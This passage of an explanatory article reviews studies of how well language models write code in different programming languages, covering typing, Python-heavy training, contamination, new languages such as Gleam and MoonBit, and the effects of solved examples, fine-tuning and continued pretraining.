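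Ivanova and colleagues report weaker results in "statically typed or less prevalent languages". They count eight of the languages as statically, or strictly, typed: C++, Java, Go, Rust, C#, Kotlin, Scala and TypeScript. The other four (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and PHP) form the untyped group. Averaging the scores in the table within each group tests the claim:

| Model | Eight typed languages | Four untyped languages | Untyped without Python |
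|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 67.0% | 69.5% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 63.6% | 64.9% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 62.8% | 63.7% | 62.9% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 20.4% | 27.3% | 15.0% |

For GPT-OSS-120B, the typed languages trail the untyped ones by 2.5 points. Scala and C# account for the whole gap, since the other six typed languages average 70.7%, slightly above the untyped ones. For Qwen3-235B the difference is only 1.3 points, while scores within the typed group range from 47.7% to 75.8%. When Python is excluded, the typed languages score higher for two of the four models and nearly the same for a third. Strict typing therefore explains little of the variation. C++ and Java, both strictly typed, are the two best languages after Python, averaged over all 24 models.

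TypeScript and JavaScript, which share most of their syntax, make a closer comparison. JavaScript scored higher for 19 of the 24 models, but the median difference was less than one point. The largest difference favored TypeScript, in which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8%, compared with 6.3% in JavaScript. The model scored at least 23% in every other language, so the cause is more likely a recurring error specific to that model, such as reading input incorrectly, than the language. The two languages also differed in runtime as well as types. The JavaScript programs ran on Node.js and the TypeScript programs on Deno, which has its own functions for reading input and by default does not check types before it runs a program.

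Strict typing changes how programs fail. Ivanova and colleagues found many more compile errors in C++, Java, Rust and Go than in Python, although wrong answers were still the most common failure in almost every language. Some of the programs that compilers rejected would probably have failed the tests anyway, as most of Codex's rejected TypeScript programs did.

Group averages cannot separate the effect of typing from that of other language properties. Contest programmers favor C++ and Java, so models have probably been trained on far more contest solutions in those languages than in Scala. Rust restricts which parts of a program may use a piece of memory, in addition to ordinary type checking. Reading input also takes more work in some languages than in others.

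The low Scala and C# scores may also come from old compilers. The paper's main text lists recent software, including .NET 8 for C#, but its appendix lists Mono 6.12 for C# and Scala 2.11.8, from 2016. If the appendix is correct, models lost points for writing modern code. Many contest solutions need a priority queue, a structure that returns the smallest item first, and C# gained a built-in one only with .NET 6, which came out after Mono 6.12. GPT-OSS-120B's scores over several attempts fit this explanation. Its pass@10 was 84.0% in both Scala and C#, close to its 87.0% in Python, so it could usually write a working program within ten tries but often failed on any one try. Old compilers cannot fully explain the low scores, since DeepSeek-R1 did about as well in Scala as in its other languages.

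### Python overfitting

Overfitting usually means that a model has adapted so closely to its training data that it does worse on other data, but Ivanova and colleagues use it for models whose ability to solve problems is largely tied to Python. As evidence, they plot each model's Python score against its average over all twelve languages, and almost every model does better in Python.

The clearest cases are two Nvidia models that Ivanova and colleagues describe as having no explicit training in multiple programming languages. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64.4% in Python and averaged 18.9% in the other eleven languages, while OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-1.1-32B scored 56.0% in Python and averaged 16.5% in the others. The second model shares its name with a training set, OpenCodeReasoning, which *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) describes as about 600,000 problems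 with Python solutions.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model of the same size without this training, scored 27.5% in Python and 24.7% in Rust. Nvidia's training thus seems to have taught OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B a way of solving hard problems that works mainly when the answer is in Python, and it may also have made the model worse at Rust. StarCoder similarly lost most of its ability in Ruby after extra training on Python. Repeated attempts help only a little, as OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's pass@10 was 18.3% in Rust, against 84.0% in Python.

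The five models with the highest overall averages all scored one or two points higher in C++ than in Python, so the wider claim that "Python consistently outperforms other languages" does not hold for the strongest models. These gaps are too small to show that C++ is easier for them. Python's lead in the average over 24 models comes mostly from weaker models and from those with a large share of Python in their later training.

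### Contamination that differs by language

Ivanova and colleagues also report that contamination varies by programming language. They plotted the ten best models' scores month by month and found higher scores on older problems, with drops where the problems passed the models' training cutoffs. In the main text they attribute the higher scores to pretraining exposure.

The appendix is more cautious. It notes that the decline looks the same in every language, which suggests a common cause, and offers a second explanation, that contest problems have become harder. If models with different cutoffs declined at different dates, that could distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison is difficult here because the leading Qwen and DeepSeek models all have listed cutoffs in October or November 2024.

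If leaked solutions helped mainly in their own language, scores should have fallen furthest in the languages with the most published solutions. As another check, the table compares Qwen3-32B's scores in reasoning mode on the whole collection with its scores on the newest problems, about an eighth of the total.

| Language | All problems | February to May 2025 | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the first score |
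|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 77.5% | 57.6% | 19.9 | 26% |
| Java | 73.3% | 56.0% | 17.3 | 24% |
| C++ | 70.2% | 55.3% | 14.9 | 21% |
| Kotlin | 54.5% | 46.4% | 8.1 | 15% |
| Rust | 51.4% | 40.1% | 11.3 | 22% |
| Scala | 48.1% | 35.6% | 12.5 | 26% |

Python lost the most points, but it also started with the highest score. As a share of the original score, Scala fell as far as Python, and Rust about as far as C++. Harder problems would produce this pattern, and so would leaks if a model could reuse a memorized solution in another language. The pattern gives little support to the claim that contamination differs by language.

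The date filter works only if the cutoff dates are right. Ivanova and colleagues list 5 August 2025 as the approximate cutoff for the GPT-OSS models, a date later than the newest test problems. OpenAI released the models that day and gives their cutoff as June 2024, so the listed date is probably not the real cutoff. The paper lists no cutoff for the two Nemotron models, and some of their high Python scores could come from problems they had seen in training.

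A comparison of two database languages gives weaker evidence of how large the effect of published solutions might be. HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages*, a contributed article, reports scores on 321 LeetCode problems that can be answered in either MySQL or Oracle SQL, two dialects of SQL. LeetCode has about one-fifteenth as many published solutions in Oracle SQL as in MySQL. All five models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, scored 10 to 19 points lower in Oracle SQL. Most of the problems are older than the models' cutoffs, so the gap could reflect memorized MySQL answers, greater familiarity with MySQL in general, or both.

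### Rarer languages: Ag-LiveCodeBench-X

Multi-LCB covers twelve popular languages. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used the same source to test five less common ones: Lua, R, Julia, OCaml and Fortran. Their benchmark, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, starts with the 880 problems in an earlier LiveCodeBench release, drops the 381 that come with Python starter code and keeps the 499 that already use text input and output. Adding a language requires a file of four or five lines that specifies how to install the language, how to run a program and what to put in the prompt. Adding OCaml and Fortran this way took about an hour each.

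They ran the models with reasoning switched off, so the scores are not comparable with those of the reasoning models above. They also published no Python score on the 499 problems, so the size of the gap to Python is unknown. The table shows pass@1 and each language's share of The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training.

| Language | Share of The Stack v2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
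|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 0.53% | 25% | 22% | not reported |
| R | 0.35% | 13% | 17% | not reported |
| Julia | 0.10% | 22% | 26% | not reported |
| Fortran | 0.07% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| OCaml | not reported | 7% | 2% | 6% |

Resource level does not predict these scores well. Julia and Fortran have similar shares of the collection, but Qwen3-32B solved 26% of the problems in Julia and 1% in Fortran. R has more than three times as much code as Julia but scored lower. Julia's syntax is closer to Python's, which may help. R has several ways to read text input, and only one works regardless of how the program is started. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues left their advice on this out of the prompts when they tested the models.

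Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, reached 12% in Fortran when it could reason before answering. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues wrote that the benchmark was still challenging for leading models in February 2026, but models from late 2026 may well do better.

One of their experiments suggests that many of these failures come from the language rather than the problems. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 5,369 contest problems in Fortran, rewarding it only when a program passed all the tests. Its score on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X rose from 0% to 15%, well above Sonnet 4's. Training changes the model's weights, so this is not a prompting score, but it shows that the model could solve some of these problems after practice writing Fortran.

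The errors changed in the same way when they trained the model on OCaml. Sonnet 4 classified the mistakes in a sample of the model's programs from before and after training. The share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because flaws in the method become visible only when the rest of the program is sound.

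## Languages released after the models were trained

The wide gap between Julia and Fortran on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know how much of either language a model saw in training. A language released after a model's training data ended removes most of this doubt, since its release date limits how much the model can have seen. If a model solves a task in Python but fails it in the new language, the difficulty of the task cannot be the reason. A memorized Python solution also helps less, because the model still has to write it in a language it hardly knows.

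Giagnorio and colleagues tested four models on two such languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam's first stable version came out on 4 March 2024, and the MoonBit compiler became available on 18 December 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini have training data up to October 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B has data up to March 2024. Alibaba has not published a cutoff for the fourth model, Qwen 3 32B.

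The models' training data may have included some Gleam and MoonBit code, though probably very little. Programmers were using Gleam before version 1, and GitHub already held a few hundred Gleam repositories by March 2024. Alibaba lists 92 supported programming languages for Qwen 2.5 Coder and 358 for Qwen 3, and neither list includes Gleam or MoonBit. Giagnorio and colleagues take the omission only as a sign that Alibaba does not advertise support for the two languages.

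### What Gleam and MoonBit look like

Gleam is a functional language, which means that programs mostly combine functions and do not change stored values step by step. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes an agent system written in Gleam, lists its main rules. The compiler checks all types, and data never changes once a program has created it. There are no exceptions, so a function that can fail has to return a value that records the failure. A `case` expression, which chooses between alternatives, must cover every possibility. The averaging function from the first section looks like this in Gleam, without its import lines:

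```gleam
pub fn mean_positive(numbers: List(Int)) -> Option(Float) {
  let chosen = list.filter(numbers, fn(n) { n > 0 })
  let total = int.to_float(int.sum(chosen))
  let count = int.to_float(list.length(chosen))
  case chosen {
    [] -> None
    _ -> Some(total /. count)
  }
}
```

The Gleam signature resembles the Rust one, but a model that continued in Rust syntax would soon produce invalid code. The Rust version handles the empty list with `if chosen.is_empty() { return None; }`. Gleam has no `if` statement, no `return` and no semicolons, and it divides decimals with `/.` instead of `/`.

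MoonBit is closer to Rust. Like Rust, it has `if`, `return` and loops, but it differs in details such as writing a list type as `Array[Int]`. Its documentation describes it as an "AI native" toolchain for cloud and edge computing, in beta-preview. The language was still changing while Giagnorio and colleagues ran their study, so a model trained on some early MoonBit code might write code that no longer compiles.

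### The same tasks in nine languages

Giagnorio and colleagues compared Gleam and MoonBit with the two high-resource and five low-resource languages listed in the first section. They translated the MultiPL-E versions of HumanEval and MBPP into the two new languages and kept only the tasks available in all nine languages, 154 from HumanEval and 355 from MBPP.

ChatGPT drafted the translations from a list of required changes and examples of good translations. The required changes covered vocabulary as well as code, because a Python list is called an `Array` in MoonBit. The researchers then checked the syntax automatically and corrected the results by hand. The tests ChatGPT wrote needed major repairs, since it had little knowledge of either language.

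Both benchmarks are easy, so Giagnorio and colleagues built a harder one, McEval-Hard, from McEval. Chai and colleagues had labelled McEval's tasks easy, middle or hard, with fewer than ten hard ones per language. Giagnorio and colleagues pooled the hard tasks from all 40 languages, 385 in total, and dropped 35 that had no tests, 87 duplicates, and those too closely tied to one language. They translated the remaining 227 into all nine languages, which allowed comparisons between languages that the original set could not support.

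Louis Pilfold, the creator of Gleam, reviewed a random sample of 50 Gleam tasks and mostly suggested style changes. Giagnorio and colleagues later checked 346 of the 3,061 translated tasks and found problems in 14 prompts and two test sets. Errors at that rate could shift a score by a few points but could not produce the gaps between resource levels.

Every model received zero-shot prompts and wrote ten programs per task in each language, using a low-randomness setting where one was available. This produced 66,240 programs per model and 264,960 in all.

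### Scores by resource level

In the high-resource languages, pass@1 ranged from 59% to 97%, depending on the model and benchmark. It ranged from 27% to 87% in the low-resource languages and from 0% to 20% in Gleam and MoonBit. The table gives the average over the four models, with languages ordered by number of GitHub repositories.

| Language | HumanEval | MBPP | McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
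| Python | 91.7% | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| Java | 84.5% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| R | 62.6% | 64.1% | 55.8% |
| Lua | 80.6% | 68.9% | 62.8% |
| Haskell | 61.9% | 61.5% | 49.1% |
| Julia | 74.2% | 75.4% | 54.7% |
| Racket | 67.4% | 60.4% | 36.4% |
| Gleam | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.5% |
| MoonBit | 9.6% | 16.9% | 0.9% |

The largest drop is between the low-resource and no-resource languages. Even Racket, the low-resource language with the fewest repositories, had an average HumanEval score almost twelve times Gleam's. Low-resource scores were above 50% in 49 of the 60 combinations of model, language and benchmark.

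On McEval-Hard, every model scored close to zero in the two new languages, MoonBit and Gleam. The best result was o3-mini's 1.10% in MoonBit, or 25 working programs out of 2,270. It produced four in Gleam. Yet o3-mini solved 89% of these tasks in Python, so most of the tasks were within its ability.

A comparison of o3-mini and GPT-4o suggests that stronger problem-solving does not make up for missing knowledge of a language. On the hard tasks, o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, beat GPT-4o by 30 points in Haskell and 27 in Java. In Gleam, however, it scored lower than GPT-4o on the hard tasks (0.18% against 0.97%) and on the two easier benchmarks.

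### Popularity and similarity

Among the five low-resource languages, the number of repositories was a poor predictor of how well models scored. R has the most repositories but ranked fourth on HumanEval and third on MBPP. Models scored higher in Lua than in R in all but one of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark. The exception was o3-mini on McEval-Hard, which scored 80% in R and 69% in Lua. Julia has about a twelfth as many repositories as R, but models scored higher in Julia in ten of the twelve pairings.

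Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua's similarity to Python explains its scores, which would fit Julia too. The explanation fits Haskell less well, because Haskell looks nothing like Python, yet o3-mini solved 84% of the hard tasks in it, more than in R or Lua. GPT-4o solved 54% and Qwen 3 only 27%. The amount of public Haskell code was roughly the same for all three models, so the 57-point range must come from the models and their training. Giagnorio and colleagues did not measure how similar any two languages are, so their explanation remains a guess made after seeing the scores.

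Of the two new languages, MoonBit had far fewer repositories than Gleam, especially before the models' training cutoffs, but it scored higher in ten of the twelve pairings. A likely reason is that a model can often write valid MoonBit by writing something close to Rust.

### Why trivial tasks still pass

One MBPP task asks for the volume of a cube. With a shortened description, the MoonBit prompt and a correct answer look like this:

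```
/// Compute the volume of a cube from its side.
fn volume_cube(l : Int) -> Int {
  return l * l * l;
}
```

The prompt supplies everything up to the opening brace, including the type declarations. The model adds only the `return` line, which would also be correct in Java or Rust, so it can pass without knowing any MoonBit. In Gleam the same line fails because of the `return` and the semicolon, so the model would have to write `l * l * l` alone.

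Tasks like this probably explain why the models scored higher on MBPP than on HumanEval in the new languages, the reverse of their results in Python. They also mean that a score of 10% or 20% overstates what the models know of these languages. On McEval-Hard, where few tasks can be solved in one line, almost no solutions passed.

### Syntax errors and logic errors

Giagnorio and colleagues classified each failed program as a syntactic or semantic failure. A syntactic error breaks the language's grammar, so a parser (the part of a compiler that reads the structure of code) cannot process the program. They counted every other failure as semantic, whether the program crashed or gave a wrong answer.

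Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors. The share was about two-thirds for GPT-4o, the best model in these languages, and reached 90% for o3-mini in Gleam. Since o3-mini failed about 95% of its Gleam attempts, roughly 86% of its Gleam programs did not parse. In the high- and low-resource languages, syntax errors were typically below 10% of failures.

Java was an exception, with syntax errors in about 30% of its failed programs. Giagnorio and colleagues attribute this to Java's verbosity, because a program needs class declarations, modifiers and types in the right places. The test harness could also cause such errors when it joins the model's answer to the surrounding class, for example by leaving an extra closing brace. About a quarter of the Java programs failed, so only some 8% of all Java programs had broken syntax.

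Semantic errors include more than errors of logic. A Haskell program that adds a number to a piece of text is grammatical, but the compiler rejects it for its types, so by the definition above its error is semantic. This may explain an apparent conflict with *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), which reports that models up to GPT-5 frequently write Haskell, OCaml and Scala that does not compile. Its count of compilation errors includes type errors, which a model can make often even if it has a good command of Haskell's grammar.

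The share of syntax errors in Gleam is high, but some of the programs with these errors would still have failed for other reasons if their syntax had been correct.

### Solved examples and documentation in the prompt

To test whether better prompts could help, the researchers first added five solved examples to each one. They collected functions with descriptions from recent public code, 13,534 in Gleam and 2,444 in MoonBit, and removed any that appeared to match a benchmark task. For each task, a search program picked the five functions whose text was most similar to the prompt.

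With these examples, GPT-4o's pass@1 on HumanEval in Gleam rose from 7.60% to 15.45%. The paired results work out to 137 attempts that succeeded only with the examples and 16 that succeeded only without them. The gain is clearly real, although about five in six attempts still failed. On MBPP the score rose from 20.31% to 30.37%, but on McEval-Hard it rose only from 0.97% to 1.23%.

Scores in MoonBit improved much more. Although o3-mini seemed to have learned almost no MoonBit in training, five examples, about a page of code, raised its score from 7% to 39% on HumanEval, from 15% to 46% on MBPP and from 1% to 12% on McEval-Hard.

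The second method retrieved documentation and added summaries of it to the prompt. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, wrote a plan for the task in plain language and turned each step into a question, such as how to sort a list. It then used each question to search the official documentation and summarized the best matches.

Examples beat documentation in 15 of the 24 combinations of model, benchmark and language. A fair coin would land heads at least that often about 15% of the time, so the scores alone are weak evidence that examples are better. Syntax errors are stronger evidence. Examples reduced them by 15.36% and documentation by 8.94%, and examples reduced them more for all four models in both languages. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that models learn an unfamiliar grammar more easily from code than from text about code. Documentation did better in at least one case, GPT-4o on hard Gleam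 tasks, where it brought the score to 2.16%.

With five examples, syntax errors still caused most failures in Gleam. In MoonBit, they caused about half of the failures for the two Qwen models and about a third for the OpenAI models.

Giagnorio and colleagues attribute MoonBit's larger gains to two things: it has less public code, so extra information should matter more, and its designers planned it to work well with language models. The first reason is doubtful because the models already did better in MoonBit than in Gleam without any help. Similarity to Rust is a simpler explanation. If a model's MoonBit is mostly Rust with a few wrong details, five examples may be enough to correct them, while Gleam requires a different way of writing programs.

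Retrieval can also miss a feature that a task needs. To test how much this mattered, the researchers compiled a manual for each language with explanations and examples of everything the benchmark tasks require. They gave Qwen 2.5 Coder the whole manual with every task. This is close to a best case, since a real user would not know the tasks in advance. In MoonBit, the model solved 32% of HumanEval and 39% of MBPP, but only 7% of McEval-Hard. In Gleam, it solved 16%, 25% and 2%. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem, at least for this model.

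### Further training as a comparison

Giagnorio and colleagues also trained the open models further, in two ways. They fine-tuned the models on the functions with descriptions, using 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and 0.5 million of MoonBit. They also continued pretraining the models to predict text, using whole code files and the official documentation, with 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit.

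Further pretraining worked better, probably because it could use much more of the available text. However, the researchers had to apply it to a base model, which continues text but has not learned to follow instructions. Pretraining the instruction-following version further would have damaged that ability.

They solved this by arithmetic on the weights. Alibaba publishes both a base version and an instruction-following version of the model, and the difference between their weights captures what the instruction training changed. Adding that difference to the newly trained base model gives it the same ability:

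new weights = trained base + (instruction-following model − original base)

The calculation takes almost no compute because it involves no training. The table shows all the methods on Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. The methods in the first three rows start from the instruction-following version, and those in the last two start from the base version.

| Method | Gleam: HumanEval | Gleam: MBPP | Gleam: McEval-Hard | MoonBit: HumanEval | MoonBit: MBPP | MoonBit: McEval-Hard |
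|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.5% | 9.8% | 0.4% | 11.0% | 17.8% | 0.9% |
| Manual in the prompt | 15.6% | 25.1% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 39.4% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 24.7% | 34.0% | 3.0% | 34.7% | 37.4% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining | 33.0% | 47.4% | 12.5% | 41.6% | 44.8% | 25.9% |
| Pretraining plus instruction transfer | 56.2% | 53.8% | 26.1% | 50.7% | 53.0% | 32.6% |

On the easier MoonBit tasks, the manual did about as well as fine-tuning. The methods differ much more on the hard tasks. Giagnorio and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. Averaged over both models and both languages, McEval-Hard scores reached about 15% after further pretraining and just over 25% after the transfer. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen 2.5 Coder solves 33% of the same tasks in Racket. Training on 13.7 million tokens, followed by the transfer, thus brought Qwen 2.5 Coder's MoonBit score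 roughly level with its Racket score.

Fine-tuning is not always such a clear gain over prompting. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), found that fine-tuning could lower scores in low-resource languages, while more examples in the prompt helped. A small training set may add little when a model already knows the language fairly well.

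Constrained decoding is another option, which Giagnorio and colleagues left for future work. This method blocks any token that would break the language's grammar as the model generates code. It should remove most syntax errors without changing the weights, but the model could still call library functions that don't exist or use real ones incorrectly.

### Newer models and larger programs

The four models are old as of late 2026, the tasks are single functions, and two languages are a small sample. Gleam programmers mostly build web services and distributed systems, which these tasks do not cover. MoonBit has newer results, but they come from a very different kind of test.

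*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 22 large tasks in MoonBit, such as writing a program that reads ZIP files or parses Python code. Several of the researchers had helped to design the language. They chose it because models' training data contains little MoonBit code, so models can't copy a near-identical solution. Each model worked as an agent that could read the specification, run the compiler and a tenth of the tests, correct its code and submit repeatedly. A task counted as solved only if the program passed every hidden test.

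| Model | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 19 of 22 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 of 6 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 17 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 15 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 10 of 22 |

These solutions run to hundreds or thousands of lines. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a working Python parser of nearly 8,000 lines in a little over two hours. Six other models tried only the six easy tasks, and none solved more than two. Kimi K2.5 solved two but passed 92% of the tests on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none but passed 76%. Many of these two models' programs must have compiled to score this high, so their remaining errors were often in details of the specification. Qwen3-Max averaged only 14%.

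In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI) also produced at least one working chess engine in each of 17 languages, including legacy and esoteric ones. Only engines in mainstream compiled languages played strongly.

The large contrast with GPT-4o's 1% on McEval-Hard has several possible causes. The newer models are stronger, and they may have seen more MoonBit code in training, since the language's compiler had been public for over a year by February 2026. They also had a compiler that reported each syntax error, whereas a model answering a single prompt gets no such feedback. Zhang and colleagues set no matching tasks in Python or Rust, so their results do not measure how much MoonBit's newness still lowers these models' performance.

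## How many solved examples to show, and which ones

Giagnorio and colleagues found that five solved examples raised o3-mini's score on HumanEval in MoonBit from 7% to 39%. In other experiments, solved examples brought small gains, no gains or losses. The effect depends largely on what the model lacks, because examples can supply only some kinds of missing knowledge.

### What a solved example can supply

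A model chooses each token based on the prompt, so notation in a solved example becomes more likely in the answer. For example, Julia's function for adding an item to a list is `push!`, but models sometimes write `push`, its name in many other languages. A solved Julia task that uses `push!` shows the model the right name.

An example can also show what form the answer should take. *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* describes a HumanEval problem in R that asks for a list of numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model, got the arithmetic right but returned a vector, although the prompt asked for a list. In simplified form, the difference is small:

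```r
# returns a vector, so the tests fail
(numbers - low) / (high - low)

# returns a list, so the tests pass
as.list((numbers - low) / (high - low))
```

When the prompt included two examples of Python functions translated into R, the model copied how the examples built a list, and its code passed. The examples did not involve rescaling, which the model could already do.

The form of the answer probably also explains a large gain reported in 2024. Tao, Yu and colleagues wrote solutions to the HumanEval problems by hand in 14 languages for *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation* (2024). They had Meta's Code Llama models translate these solutions between Python and the other 13 languages. Each prompt contained the program to translate and the function's signature in the target language. The table gives the share of first translations that produced the same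 output as the original.

| Direction | Model | No examples | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Python | Code Llama 7B | 60.3% | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| From Python | Code Llama 13B | 63.5% | 64.5% | 66.9% |
| From Python | Code Llama 34B | 51.0% | 69.6% | 73.2% |
| To Python | Code Llama 7B | 76.2% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| To Python | Code Llama 13B | 82.4% | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| To Python | Code Llama 34B | 67.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

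Two examples raised the largest model's score by 22 points when translating from Python and 17 points when translating to Python, while the smaller models gained less than four points. Without examples, the largest model, at 34B, had scored below the smallest one in both directions, but it is unlikely to have been worse at programming. These were base models, so the 34B model may often have failed to answer a bare request with a clean program. The first example accounted for 19 of the 22 points, which also suggests that the examples helped mainly by showing the model what an answer looks like.

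### Two examples in R and Racket

*Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* compares several kinds of prompt with each other and with fine-tuning. The researchers tested six instruction-following models: DeepSeek Coder with 1, 7 and 33 billion weights, Code Llama with 7 and 13 billion, and GitHub Copilot, whose size is unknown. They first ran the models without examples on HumanEval problems in six languages. The average pass@1 was 57% in Python, 47% in Java, 44% in Lua, 37% in Julia, 23% in R and 19% in Racket. They chose R and Racket for the main experiment because these had the lowest scores.

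They then tried three additions to the prompt:

- Translation pairs: two Python functions, each with its equivalent in R or Racket.
- Solved examples: the same two R or Racket functions with a description of each, but without the Python versions.
- Translation rules: a list of Python constructs, such as loops and error handling, with their counterparts in R or Racket.

Because the pairs and the solved examples contain the same R or Racket code, any difference between them comes from what accompanies that code.

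The researchers fine-tuned the models on 37,592 R functions and 40,489 Racket functions from an earlier project, which used StarCoder to translate Python functions and kept only the translations that passed tests. The table gives pass@1 on 161 problems. Copilot has no fine-tuning score because outsiders cannot train it.

| Model | Language | Task only | Translation pairs | Translation rules | Solved examples | Fine-tuning |
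|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | R | 13.9% | 13.8% | 13.4% | 14.1% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | R | 29.6% | 32.1% | 30.0% | 30.9% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | R | 30.2% | 36.5% | 33.6% | 38.3% | 25.3% |
| Code Llama 7B | R | 13.9% | 15.8% | 12.3% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Code Llama 13B | R | 15.2% | 18.9% | 17.2% | 19.7% | 16.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | R | 32.7% | 37.3% | 34.4% | 41.1% | – |
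| DeepSeek Coder 1B | Racket | 7.0% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 8.4% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | Racket | 20.4% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Racket | 32.5% | 36.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 28.0% |
| Code Llama 7B | Racket | 11.2% | 12.1% | 11.1% | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| Code Llama 13B | Racket | 14.8% | 16.1% | 14.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | Racket | 24.3% | 27.1% | 25.1% | 25.7% | – |

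In R, larger models gained more from the solved examples. DeepSeek Coder gained 0.2 points at 1B, 1.3 at 7B and 8.1 at 33B. The researchers suggest that very small models cannot interpret complex prompts. The pattern is weaker in Racket, where the 7B model gained slightly more than the 33B model and Code Llama 13B lost a point.

Solved examples added an average of 2.9 points over the twelve rows, translation pairs 2.5 and translation rules 0.7. The rules lowered the score in half the rows. The researchers recommend translation pairs as a "safe bet" because they lowered a score only once, by 0.1 points. But the choice between pairs and solved examples matters little, and the Python versions seem to add nothing on average.

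Many of the gains are too small to be reliable. The researchers generated 50 programs per problem, but at a low-randomness setting, so the number of problems still limits the precision. One percentage point is fewer than two of the 161 problems. The 8.4-point gain for Copilot in R is about 14 problems, which is more convincing.

Fine-tuning raised the Racket scores of the four smaller models by 7 to 11 points, far more than any prompt did. In R, it added at most three points and lowered DeepSeek Coder 7B's score. Fine-tuning lowered the 33B model's score by about five points in each language. With solved examples instead, the model scored 13 points higher in R and 8 points higher in Racket than the fine-tuned version.

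The researchers suspect that 40,000 functions are too few to update so many weights usefully. Data quality may matter too, because StarCoder, which wrote the training functions, is weaker in these languages than DeepSeek Coder 33B. After fine-tuning, the 7B and 33B models scored about the same in R (26.4% and 25.3%) and not far apart in Racket (31.7% and 28.0%), as one would expect if the quality of the training functions determined the scores. The researchers used default training settings and three passes over the data, so a more careful set-up might have avoided the losses. An extra stage of training on Python-to-R or Python-to-Racket translation did not help.

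### From no examples to 625

Models with very long context windows can take hundreds of examples, and many-shot prompts have improved results in several other fields. *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails* (Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also improve code translation. The study covered all 30 pairs of source and target language among C, C++, C#, Java, Go and Python. For each pair, three of Google's Gemini models translated 200 programs from the CodeTransOcean benchmark with 0, 5, 25, 125 and 625 examples in the prompt. This gave 6,000 translations for each model and number of examples, and 90,000 in all. The examples were picked at random from a separate part of the benchmark.

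The table gives the compile rate, which the paper calls "Pass@1". The paper's "Success@1" is what other studies call pass@1.

| Examples in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 57.4% | 55.1% |
| 25 | 61.8% | 61.8% | 55.9% |
| 625 | 56.4% | 57.9% | 54.8% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash both peaked at 61.8% with 25 examples, then lost most of the gain when given more. Each figure comes from 6,000 translations, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. The Lite model's score barely changed with examples, and the differences could be noise. The researchers tested only five amounts, so the best number for the other two models could be anywhere between 5 and 125.

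A prompt with 25 examples had about 22,000 tokens, and one with 625 had about 550,000. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the larger prompt cost 21 times as much per translation and gave a worse result.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues describe the peak as one in "functional correctness", although it is a peak in the compile rate. They give both measures for twelve language pairs, averaged over all models and numbers of examples. Some of them are:

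| Translation | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| C# to C++ | 97% | 22% |
| Python to C++ | 97% | 16% |
| C to Java | 59% | 22% |
| C++ to Python | 43% | 22% |
| Go to C# | 45% | 23% |
| Java to Go | 12% | 5% |
| Python to Go | 8% | 3% |

Nearly all the C++ programs counted as compiled, compared with fewer than half of the Python programs, yet the C++ programs were correct no more often. The Python figure is odd because Python checks little more than basic syntax before running a program, and models rarely get that wrong. The test system may have counted other problems, such as a missing library, as compile errors. The Go compiler rejects programs with unused variables or imports, which may explain part of Go's very low rates. The compile rate therefore partly measures the test set-up, and some of the gain from the first few examples could come from showing the model what form of program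 the set-up accepts.

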